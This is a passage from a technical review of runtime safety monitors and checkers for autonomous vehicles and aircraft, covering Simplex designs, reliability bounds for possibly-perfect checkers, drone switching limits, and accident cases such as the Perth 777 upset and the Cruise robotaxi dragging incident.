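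The researchers combined the separate opinions into an overall figure, which gave the same detection rate as the pooled baseline but about 21 times the uncertainty. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the ratio was between 15 and 25. They regard the higher uncertainty as more honest because it reflects both the lack of data in some situations and doubt about how often each situation occurs. But they did not test either figure against later driving, so the results do not show which predicts better.

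They also tested how much the results depend on the starting assumption. Changing the assumed detection rate from 10% to 90% had almost no effect in clear daytime conditions, but moved the estimate for fog from 22% to 28%. In another test, they deliberately assigned some of the daytime results to other situations, as a car might if it misjudged the weather. They concluded that moderate mistakes of this kind only make the separate records less useful. However, the effect can be large for rare situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector performs worst. If just 1% of the clear daytime results went into that record, the formula would raise the estimated detection rate from 25% to about 51% and lower the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.03, making the car more confident in its detector in those conditions.

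Defining situations in more detail requires much more data. Ten conditions with three possible values each would produce 59,049 situations, nearly six times the number of images in the test set. The method also gives old evidence the same weight as new, so a detector that has recently deteriorated can keep a good record for a long time. It measures the detector's average performance in a situation, so it cannot show which pedestrian the detector has missed.

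This method and Herd and Heinemann's both need a way to tell whether each output was right. The simulator provided this for the traffic cones, and human labels provided it for the recorded images. A car on the road has neither, though it could compare its camera with another sensor, or check an early detection against a later, closer view of the same object. Both checks can also be wrong. People can label recordings more reliably, but the car would then receive the updated confidence only after the drive.

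## How much safety does a runtime checker add, and what must be shown about the checker?

The neural network on NASA's F-15 and the camera-guided aircraft in DARPA's taxiing trials had the same basic layout, in which a complex component performed the task, a simpler monitor checked it, and a fallback took over when the monitor detected a problem. Many such designs follow the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system kept running.

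A monitor can add a lot of safety, but the best argument for this applies only if the monitor is simple enough that it might never fail.

### Using a component that nobody can verify

Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting task in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item. A small program then checks the order in one pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

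Control is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. A Simplex monitor therefore checks whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command, and rejects the command if it might not be able to.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and gives better performance. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

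Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Zheng and colleagues propose the same design for learned components, with a monitor and a simpler controller.

### Why failure probabilities do not multiply

Suppose the main component fails in 1 situation in 1,000, and the checker also fails in 1 in 1,000. The chance that both fail together is usually higher than one in a million, the product of the two rates, because the same situations tend to be hard for both.

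For example, 99% of situations might be so easy that neither program ever fails. In the remaining 1%, each program fails a tenth of the time. Each program's overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, as before. But even if their failures are independent within the hard situations, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the result of multiplying their overall failure rates.

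The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB).

Here θA and θB are the two programs' chances of failing in a given situation, and the covariance, Cov, measures how much these chances rise and fall together. In the example, the covariance is 0.000099 and accounts for nearly all the joint failures. Engineers can estimate each program's failure rate by testing, but they rarely know the covariance.

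Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, accept that a second program can help. Experiments have shown large benefits on average, and the varied flight control programs on Airbus aircraft have apparently had no critical failure in a vast number of flying hours. However, an assessor cannot tell from an average benefit how reliable one particular system is.

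### A checker that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid using the covariance for systems with one complex part and one very simple part. Their work began with the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim credibly that it has no faults. It was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

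As in Rushby's analysis of aircraft software, a "perfect" component is one that never suffers a critical failure. (Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers can analyse separately.) Let pA be the probability that the main component fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that the checker is imperfect. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the main component succeeds, the system does not fail.
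2. If the main component fails but the checker is perfect, the checker brings the system to a safe state.
3. The system can therefore fail only if the main component fails and the checker is imperfect.
4. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect checker fails every time the main component does. The probability of system failure is then at most P(main component fails and checker is imperfect).
5. Whether the checker is perfect is a fact about the whole program, and does not vary from one demand to the next. If pA is already known, learning that the checker is imperfect does not change the chance that the main component fails on this demand. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities can be multiplied.

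P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

If the main component fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the checker has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in a million.

This figure can be worked out by supposing that a hundred teams each build a checker by the same process and one team makes a mistake. Each checker guards an identical main component that fails on 100 of a million demands. The 99 perfect checkers catch every failure, but the flawed one may catch none. In that case, there are 100 system failures in 100 million demands.

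Any single system, however, has either a perfect checker and a failure rate of zero, or a flawed checker and a failure rate as high as 1 in 10,000. The figure of 1 in a million reflects uncertainty about which kind of checker the system has. Installing the same checker in a thousand machines does not average out this uncertainty, because any flaw would be present in all of them.

Perfection is also a stronger condition than having a correct proof. A proof that a checker matches its specification is evidence that the checker is perfect, but an assessor still has to allow for mistakes in the specification, the proof tools and anything the proof leaves out. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, though they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A single critical failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, and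 engineers then have to replace the checker.

### When the doubts are linked

Multiplying pA by pB works if both are known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and these beliefs may depend on each other. For example, if the main component fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, a mistake that could also have affected the checker.

Suppose an assessor sees a 1% chance that both parts are based on badly wrong requirements. In that case both would certainly fail, and otherwise the assessor expects no failures. Then pA and pB both average 0.01. Multiplying these averages gives 0.0001, but the chance that the system fails is 0.01.

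Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by moving the shared doubts into a separate estimate, C. It stands for the probability of a fault common to both parts, such as a wrong safety requirement. If there is such a fault, they assume that the system always fails. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of pA and pB when there is no common fault. The paper suggests plausible values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB, which give a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

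Half of that figure comes from C. If engineers improved both PA and PB to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would only halve. In the earlier example, with 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, adding a C of 10⁻⁵ raises the bound from 1 in a million to 11 in a million.

British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, because some doubt about the top-level requirements always remains. Littlewood and Rushby suggest their result could mean that claims of extreme reliability deserve scepticism, or that C is too crude because it combines the chance of a real common fault with the assessor's difficulty in separating two beliefs. They are more optimistic about monitors derived from a safety case, which check something quite different from the main component's detailed requirements.

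### Intervening when nothing is wrong

Adding a checker also adds a new way to fail, because the checker can act when there is no danger. Littlewood and Rushby calculate this risk separately. For a main component that runs continuously under a monitor, they give two bounds:

- missed failures per hour ≤ M₁ + f × p₁
- unneeded interventions per hour ≤ M₂ + g × p₂

The main component fails dangerously at rate f, and p₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting these failures. p₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding false alarms, in which case it raises them at rate g. M₁ and M₂ cover faults in parts the monitor and the main component share, such as sensors.

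A missed failure requires both a dangerous failure of the main component and a flawed monitor, while an unneeded intervention requires only a flawed monitor. Suppose the main component fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, an imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, and p₁ and p₂ are both 1 in 1,000. Ignoring shared parts, the bound is 10⁻⁸ per hour for missed failures and 10⁻⁶ per hour for unneeded interventions. Unneeded interventions would therefore contribute as much to the total risk as missed failures if each did only a hundredth as much harm.

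Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider a p₁ of about 10⁻³ very useful, but think p₂ might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ when an intervention is dangerous. Engineers can relax that requirement by testing the monitor extensively for false alarms or by choosing a milder response. For example, a false alarm on the A340 with fuel in the wrong tanks would only have sent the pilots to a checklist.

A perfect monitor can also intervene wrongly if it checks the wrong thing, as on Flight 903, where the monitor treated a real roll rate as implausible. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitored property is an imperfect sign of the underlying event and works better in some situations than in others. The property's accuracy is therefore a matter of reliability, which the claim that the monitor is perfect cannot cover.

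### Almost perfect is good enough

Testing is a poor way to establish that a program is perfect, because a program that has passed a million tests might still fail once in a billion demands. If an assessor states only a few limited beliefs in advance, in the worst case even an endless series of successful tests does not increase confidence in perfection.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, respond by lowering the requirement. They call a checker "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure on demand is at most a tiny number, ε. If a reactor protection system faced two demands a year for 50 years, a quasi-perfect checker with ε at 10⁻⁴ would have about a 99% chance of getting through all 100 without failing.

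If pB now means the probability that the checker is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The new term covers a quasi-perfect checker, because the system can then fail no more often than the checker does. With pA at 1 in 10,000, pB at 1 in 100 and ε at 10⁻⁷, the bound rises only from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million.

In exchange, successful tests now count as evidence. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with ε set to 10⁻⁶. Their result depends on how often the development process produces a perfect checker and on an assumed limit on the chance of a very unreliable one. The table shows the upper limit this gives on the probability that the checker is not quasi-perfect.

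| Tests passed without failure | Process yields a perfect checker at least 90% of the time | Process yields a perfect checker at least 22% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 74% |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

The 22% comes from an experiment in which 6 of 27 versions of a program never failed in testing. Until the number of tests exceeds 1/ε, which is a million here, the result depends mainly on the quality of the development process. If that process usually produces flawed checkers, testing cannot make up for it unless engineers can run millions of realistic tests.

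Zhao and colleagues also show how much a small remaining doubt can matter. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻², with ε at 10⁻⁷. The assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than 2 demands in 10 million. But the average failure probability could still be as high as 5%, because nothing limits pA and pB if those beliefs are wrong. If the assessor is also certain that pA is below 10⁻³ and pB is below 10⁻¹, the average is at most about 5 in a million. Assessors therefore need to state a believable worst case as well as their main estimate.

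### From detection to safety

These calculations cover whether the checker detects a failure. A reactor can then shut down, but an aircraft or a drone needs a working fallback. Littlewood and Rushby leave recovery to later research. An ordinary fallback brings back the problem of covariance, since the situation that made the main controller fail may make the fallback fail too. Engineers can avoid this only by making the fallback simple enough to be possibly perfect, like the checker, or by proving which states it can recover from.

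Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, set out what such a proof requires. SOTER is a programming framework for robots. The programmer supplies a complex controller, a fallback and a definition of the safe states, and the compiler generates the module that decides which controller is in charge. The main conditions are:

- from any safe state, the fallback keeps the system in safe states for as long as it has control
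- the decision module and both controllers each run at least once in every period Δ
- the complex controller regains control only in states from which no possible command could make the system unsafe within 2Δ

While the complex controller is in charge, the module also calculates every state the system could reach within 2Δ, whatever the controller commands. If any of these states is unsafe, the fallback takes over. Desai and colleagues prove that a system that starts safe and meets these conditions stays safe. The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller except the range of commands it can issue, so the controller can be a neural network or another company's software.

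A drone flying towards a wall shows why the module looks two periods ahead. Suppose it flies at 8 m/s, can speed up or brake at 4 m/s², and checks its state every 0.1 seconds. It needs 8 metres to stop (8² ÷ (2 × 4)), so "safe" must mean that the wall is at least one braking distance away. At this speed, a drone 5 metres from the wall has not crashed yet, but the fallback can no longer stop it in time.

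Up to 0.1 seconds can pass before the next check, and another 0.1 seconds before the fallback sends its first command. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates the drone throughout, so it covers 1.68 metres and reaches 8.8 m/s. The drone then needs another 9.68 metres to stop. The fallback must therefore take over if the wall is less than about 11.4 metres away.

If the module looked only one period ahead, its limit would be about 9.6 metres. A drone 9.7 metres from the wall would pass the check. At the next check, it would be 8.88 metres away and moving at 8.4 m/s, and the module would switch to the fallback. If the fallback's first command came 0.1 seconds later, the drone would be 8.02 metres away and need 9.68 metres to stop.

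Some designs can act before the next check. In Sarwar and colleagues' cruise control example, commands arrive once a second. The enforcer calculated that the gap would fall below 100 metres at 5.22 seconds, so it inserted a command at that moment to hold the speed instead of waiting until the sixth second.

The 11.4-metre limit is reliable only if the braking figure used to calculate it is accurate. If a heavy load reduces the drone's braking to 3 m/s², it needs 12.9 metres to stop from 8.8 m/s and hits the wall. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), safe switching is limited by knowledge of the states from which the fallback can recover. If engineers overestimate this set of states, the monitor switches too late, and if they underestimate it, the monitor takes control from the complex controller when it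 was doing no harm.

The monitor also needs accurate information about the drone and its surroundings. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's estimates of its own position and speed are accurate within known bounds. If the distance estimate could be half a metre too long, the limit in the example would rise to 11.9 metres. Their case study also assumes that there is no wind and that every obstacle is stationary and known in advance. Under those conditions, the system kept simulated and real drones safe in tests with unreliable controllers and deliberately inserted bugs. These results are good evidence for the switching method, but they do not show that a drone could find the obstacles for itself.

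Finally, a fault in the complex component must not spread to the simple parts. Sha lists this protection among the things to verify, along with the timing and correct operation of the simple component. One solution is to put the simple controller on a separate configurable chip, where a fault in the main computer's operating system cannot reach it.

Some newer designs let the safe and complex components communicate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier system, Neural Simplex, whose safe controller sends limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to perception. Information sent to the complex component cannot corrupt the checker, but if a design also sends information back to the checker, engineers have to show that wrong information cannot make it overlook a hazard.

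### Proving the monitor correct

A runtime verification tool can generate a monitor from a formula, but the tool may contain errors. In *Towards Certified Runtime Verification*, Blech, Falcone and Becker (2012) used the theorem prover Coq to prove the correctness of monitors' transition functions, the rules that update a monitor's state when an event occurs. They then extracted executable code from the verified functions and tried it in an automotive application.

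For the A340's fuel monitor, a proof of this kind could show that the rules for starting, stopping and resetting the timer match the formula in every possible sequence of events. That would remove one source of doubt from pB, but engineers would still need separate evidence for the fuel readings, the monitor's timing and the choice of a ten-minute deadline.

### Can a learned monitor be possibly perfect?

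A checker can plausibly be perfect if it is a small program with a timer, but not if it is a neural network that judges whether an image looks unfamiliar, because the network's developers expect it to be wrong sometimes. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes statistical guarantees for learned components and their monitors, such as a guarantee that the error rate is very probably below a small limit. It describes a guarantee of no failures as infeasible because the system's surroundings are too uncertain.

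A learned monitor's failure rate therefore varies with the situation, so the covariance must be accounted for again. Quasi-perfection does not help much either, because the drone monitor described earlier missed at least 13% of unsafe states, far from one failure in a million.

Engineers could instead measure how many of the main component's failures the learned monitor misses. Suppose the main component fails on 1 demand in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1% of these failures, they would have to observe about 300 failures without a miss, which would take about three million demands. But three million demands without a system failure would support the same overall failure rate, one in a million demands, even if nobody had analysed the monitor. The possibly-perfect argument was valuable because it avoided such testing, and a learned monitor loses that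 advantage.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* keeps machine learning out of the guards in its worked example, even though the sensor they protect against uses it. The guards need more assurance than the sensor, and machine learning could make their behaviour impossible to verify.

A large runtime model raises a different difficulty because the check depends on whether the model matches the world, for instance whether two sensors fail independently. Engineers might in principle prove that a model checker such as PRISM calculates correctly, despite its size, but this would not show that the model is accurate. Like the property monitored on Flight 903, a model can be accurate in one situation and wrong in another. Its accuracy is a question of reliability, so a system that relies on the model cannot claim possible perfection for the whole check.

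The sorting example and Rushby's proposal for checkable proofs suggest a partial solution, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. A runtime model could propose a plan, and a simple monitor could check that the plan keeps the machine within limits that engineers have already proved safe.

This works only where a simple check exists. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want developers to treat learned components as untrusted and guard them from outside, preferably with highly assured conventional software. They accept that a guard for perception may itself need AI, because perception is difficult without it. They want such a guard to differ from the main component and be demonstrably more reliable.

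A learned checker's failure rate is a weaker basis for a safety claim than a conventional checker's probability of being perfect. Suppose a learned checker fails on 1 demand in 100,000 and the main component on 1 in 10,000. The main component might also fail every time the checker does, so without further evidence an assessor can claim only that the system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000. With the same main component, a conventional checker that has a 99% chance of being perfect supports a claim of no more than 1 in 1,000,000, provided that the two parts share no fault.

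## What can a running system not find out about itself?

A runtime check is a program, so its answer depends only on the readings it receives and the data it has stored. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same readings and leave the same stored data, the check gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them. No improvement to the program can change this. But many runtime checks fail for reasons that engineers can correct, such as a record that the software never consulted.

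### Conditions that the readings do not reveal

Rushby uses the 2005 Boeing 777 upset near Perth to illustrate an assumption that software could not check. Findings from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation make the example less clear-cut.

According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the unit that supplied the false data had six accelerometers. Number 5 failed in June 2001 and began to give falsely high readings. The unit excluded it and continued with the others, as its designers intended. But a software error made the unit lose track of this exclusion whenever it restarted. The error had no visible effect until number 6 failed on 1 August 2005, about a second before the upset. The software then excluded number 6 and started using number 5 again.

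The pilots' displays then showed the aircraft close to its maximum speed and close to a stall at the same time. The aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots.

In Rushby's summary, two accelerometers were already faulty when the unit restarted. The ATSB found that only one was, and that the aircraft's maintenance computer had recorded the fault. The aircraft therefore already had the information it needed, but the unit's software did not read that record at start-up, which was a limit of engineering.

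Other combinations of faults are impossible to identify from the readings alone. Acceleration has three components, so three accelerometers pointing in suitable directions can measure it, and the other three are spares. Suppose that no three of the six directions lie in one plane, and ignore gravity. Numbers 3 and 4 show non-zero values in a certain proportion, and the other four read zero. This has two possible explanations:

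- the aircraft is not accelerating, and numbers 3 and 4 are faulty
- the aircraft is accelerating in the one direction that numbers 1 and 2 cannot sense, and numbers 5 and 6 are stuck at zero

Both explanations involve two faults and produce the same six readings. A program could favour the second explanation because failed accelerometers usually read zero, but accelerometer 5 on the 777 had failed with high readings.

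The best remedy is information from another source. The 777's flight computer compared the unit's output with that of a backup unit, which had its own accelerometers, and this made the first pitching movement less severe.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Writing a safety argument as a formal proof helps engineers find missing assumptions, because the proof fails if it needs a condition they haven't listed. But the proof cannot expose an assumption built into the description of the system. If engineers had described accelerometers as devices that read zero when they fail, for example, the proof could have succeeded without mentioning falsely high readings, and nobody would have thought to build a monitor for them.

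Experience in service would have seemed to support that description. The manufacturer found four other units of the same type in which two accelerometers had failed, and none had produced false output. For certification, engineers tested the unit against its stated requirements, but no test combined a falsely high accelerometer reading, a restart and a second large failure. Driscoll warns in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that designers call a failure mode "not credible" when its probability is far higher than the requirements allow.

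Similar reasoning nearly led Boeing to drop the comparison with the backup unit. Boeing kept the comparison even though analysis and testing during development had indicated that the bad outputs it guarded against could not occur, which made it seem unnecessary. Boeing also gave crews of its other aircraft a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but omitted it for the 777 because the unit's redundancy was supposed to prevent the problem.

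A system can partly compensate by looking for contradictions, which it can detect without a list of possible causes. Boeing's checklists for other aircraft listed simultaneous overspeed and stall warnings as a sign of unreliable airspeed. A program could raise an alarm for this combination without any record of how accelerometers fail. The alarm would still not show which instruments to trust, and the pilots of the 777 could not tell either.

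### Faults that the checker shares

Comparing two components can reveal only the errors they do not share. In training material on shared causes of failure, NASA (2022) points out that redundant computers often run the same software, so a software failure would normally affect all of them in the same way at the same time. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, its two guidance units ran identical software and both shut down because of the same numeric overflow, the backup slightly before the active one.

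Rushby is more optimistic about identical components. Their internal states and sensor readings usually differ slightly, so one may keep working in conditions where the other fails. Both views can be correct, because the result depends on what triggers the fault. On the 777, the trigger was two broken accelerometers inside one unit, and a second identical unit would probably have had working ones. On Ariane 5, the trigger was the rocket's motion, which both units measured.

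Separately written software does not reliably solve the problem, because two teams can misread a requirement in the same way or receive the same mistaken requirement. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability, because the tests would take too long.

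Sensors need the same scrutiny. The 777's backup unit was independent of the main unit in some respects only:

| Measurement | Main unit | Backup unit | What a comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Six accelerometers | Four accelerometers of its own | A faulty accelerometer |
| Rotation | Six laser gyroscopes | Four fibre-optic gyroscopes of its own | A faulty gyroscope |
| Speed and altitude | Air pressure from probes and ports | The same air pressure data | A calculation error, but not a blocked port |

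In October 1996, a Boeing 757 crashed into the sea off Lima, killing 70 people, after blocked ports gave its crew false speeds and altitudes. Two computers that read the same blocked ports would give matching false readings. A satellite position could reveal the error because it does not depend on air pressure. Air traffic control radar measures an aircraft's speed over the ground independently, but the altitude on a controller's screen normally comes from the aircraft's own transponder, which reports the same air pressure data. The crew of the 777 checked its speed and altitude with air traffic control, but probably only the speed was an independent measurement.

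Engineers can reduce, but not eliminate, what a checker shares with the system it checks. Both run on the same aircraft, and someone has to decide what counts as safe for both.

### Models that have stopped matching

The 777's unit also kept a very small model of itself, a list of which accelerometers worked. After each restart, the list wrongly included accelerometer 5, so calculations based on it could be correct and still produce a false result. Cheng and colleagues write that the quality of assurance tasks that use models at runtime depends directly on the quality of the models.

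One remedy is to let information expire. After a restart, the unit could have marked every accelerometer as "unknown" until it passed a test or the maintenance record confirmed its condition. Zheng and colleagues similarly propose that components explicitly report "unknown" or "degraded" when their assumptions no longer hold, and that other software should not treat a world model as unquestionably true. However, a system that stops relying on old information will sometimes reject a working part. From 1998, the 777's designers instead allowed the software to reinstate a component after a temporary fault if it detected no further problem.

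A system can also compare its model's predictions with what happens, but this takes time when the model concerns rare events. Suppose a drone's model puts a sensor's failure rate at 1% of readings, but the true rate has risen to 3%. In 300 readings, the model predicts three failures, but there will be nine on average. If the drone raises an alarm at eight or more failures, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%, but the chance of detecting the change is only about two-thirds.

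At one reading a second, those 300 readings take five minutes. If the modelled rate were one in a million and the true rate three in a million, the same test would need three million readings, or about 35 days. A single machine may never run long enough to check the smallest probabilities in its safety case. A large fleet can collect the evidence sooner, provided its machines and operating conditions are similar.

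### When can a system detect the unfamiliar?

Basic statistics limits how well any detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs. Suppose engineers know exactly how often each reading occurs in familiar conditions and in one unfamiliar condition. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions give to any set of readings. D is 0 if the readings are statistically identical, and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector,

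detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + D.

This follows from the definition of D, because the readings that trigger an alarm are one such set. Suppose D is 0.2 for camera images of wet roads and black ice. If engineers accept false alarms on 1% of wet-road images, no detector can recognise more than 21% of the black-ice images. Adding another measurement, such as road temperature, can raise D but never lower it, because a detector can ignore the extra information.

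Engineers usually do not know what an unfamiliar condition will look like, so they cannot guarantee that a detector will catch it. Any useful detector has to accept some readings, and an unfamiliar condition might produce only readings that the detector accepts.

An accident in 2008 shows how a filter can leave such a gap. A Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down near Learmonth, Australia, after one of its data units sent false spikes. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, the method for processing one type of data was generally effective but could not handle several spikes within a short time. This was the only known time in 28 million flight hours that the weakness led to a pitch-down command.

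The data unit's own failure was just as hard to anticipate. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* reports three known occurrences in over 128 million hours of operation. At that rate, a single unit on a test bench would fail this way about once every 4,900 years on average.

Detection becomes possible if engineers can limit the kinds of novelty they need to consider. For example, a detector could raise an alarm whenever a reading is further than a set distance from every training example. It will make no mistakes if two conditions hold:

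- every familiar reading is within that distance of at least one training example
- every unfamiliar reading is further than that from all of them

The first condition quickly becomes harder to meet as the number of measurements grows. If examples must be 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, engineers need about ten examples for one measurement, a thousand for three and ten billion for ten. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, but images of real scenes make up only a tiny part of the possible combinations, so detectors can do better than this calculation suggests. The second condition fails for black ice that looks like a wet road.

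Other detectors raise an alarm for readings that were rare in training, but rarity depends on how engineers record the data. Suppose a car's speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 m/s, and the detector rejects the 5% of values that are most thinly spread. If engineers record the square of the speed, which determines braking distance, the detector rejects speeds above 19 m/s, but if they record the time the car takes to travel one metre, it rejects speeds below 1 m/s for the same drives. Engineers who choose a scale therefore assume, perhaps unintentionally, what novelty will look like.

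The Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next case will be of a type nobody has recorded before. It is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. If a fleet has recorded 100,000 obstacles, and 40 types have appeared only once, the chance that the next obstacle will be of a new type is about 1 in 2,500. The estimate assumes that the cases are independent and that the surroundings do not change. It can help engineers decide whether they have collected enough data, but it does not help a car recognise the new obstacle.

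Zheng and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion without this mathematics. They write that in open-ended surroundings, perception alone cannot remove all uncertainty about what the sensors have observed.

### Warnings that come too late

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late for the system to respond. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had less than a second to avoid a pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the collision from two reports that Cruise commissioned, and advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favourably as possible.

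The taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing against the signal walked across the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit the pedestrian, who landed in the taxi's path.

| Seconds before the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.8 | The taxi's predictions show that the Nissan and the pedestrian may collide |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian, in view of the taxi's camera |
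| 2.0 | The taxi's software loses continuous track of the pedestrian |
| 0.78 | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| 0.41 | The software predicts an imminent collision |
| 0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |

When the pedestrian entered its lane, the taxi was travelling at about 8.2 m/s. If it could brake at 8 m/s², it needed 4.2 metres to stop, which left 2.3 metres. The taxi would cover that distance in about 0.3 seconds, but the order to brake came after about 0.5 seconds. Koopman also reports that immediate braking would have avoided the impact.

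The software had relevant information more than four seconds earlier, but it did not account for a possible collision between two other road users. Better engineering could therefore have produced an earlier warning. No system can detect some other dangers in time, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van just in front of a car.

A wider safety margin helps in both situations. At half the speed and the same distance, the taxi would have needed about 1.1 metres to stop and would have had 1.3 seconds to react, more than its actual delay of half a second. It had accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that the lane would be clear in time.

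A system can also respond too slowly to a timely warning. Cheng and colleagues point out that an extremely long adaptation can make the system less safe, so the system needs a fallback to use while it calculates.

### Responses that make things worse

The Cruise taxi stopped about 1.8 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, who was now underneath it. A twentieth of a second later it moved off again, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over.

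Several errors contributed to this decision. Parts of the taxi blocked its laser sensors' view of the area close to the body, and the software judged the type of impact using the same faulty tracking of nearby objects that had delayed the braking. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the taxi also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them.

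The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only whether components were working would probably have detected no fault. A self-check for wheel slip did help. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin, which caused the taxi to begin slowing down, but only about four seconds after it had started moving again. Without this check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

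The taxi was moving toward the kind of stopped position that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name does not guarantee minimal risk. A fallback has its own safety assumptions, in this case that nobody was under the vehicle. Koopman recommends locating every vulnerable person before the vehicle moves, and waiting briefly for remote assistance after a collision. A remote operator connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving by then.

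Waiting can also cause harm, because a stationary car blocks traffic and may obstruct an ambulance. Cruise had faced strong criticism over stranded taxis, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the decision to have them pull over automatically. After a minor scrape it may be right to clear the road, but after an impact with something unidentified, it is safer to stand still for a few seconds, even if that proves unnecessary.

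During the upset of American Airlines Flight 903, a plausibility check misjudged the plane's real roll rate and made the display computers reset and test themselves, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Safety Recommendation* (1998). This response was harmful because it took information away from the pilots. A white diagonal line replaced the main displays for two to three seconds, by the captain's estimate, and the pilots had only standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

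The NTSB (1997) attributed the accident to the crew, who let the airspeed fall until the aircraft stalled and then did not recover from the stall correctly. The aircraft survived, but one passenger was seriously injured. The case is evidence that a check can remove essential information when a crew most needs it. However, the check did not cause the upset, and the case does not show how much losing the information affected the outcome. The NTSB recommended changing the software to prevent resets during an upset, and warning crews about them in the meantime.

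The aviation journalist Learmount describes another such upset, during icing, in which both pilots' attitude displays went dark well before the aircraft reached the equipment's specified limits. Production-line tests had not covered those limits.

Flight 903 would have been safer if the displays had kept showing the roll angle with a warning that it might be wrong. If the data had been false, the pilots could have compared it with the standby instruments.

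### Which remedies help with which limits?

Diverse sensors, wider margins and diagnosis of the whole system each address particular limits. Rushby describes a diagnosis method that starts with a model in which every component works. If the model's behaviour does not match the system's observations, a program replaces components in the model with faulty versions until the two match. The program normally gives priority to the explanation with the fewest faults.

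On Flight 903, a real upset explained the roll rate, the stall warning and the rapid descent without any fault. Taken together, the three would have been good reason for a program to leave the displays on. But the preference for few faults is an assumption. On the 777, a diagnostic program that had lost the record of accelerometer 5's fault might have diagnosed a single fault, in accelerometer 6.

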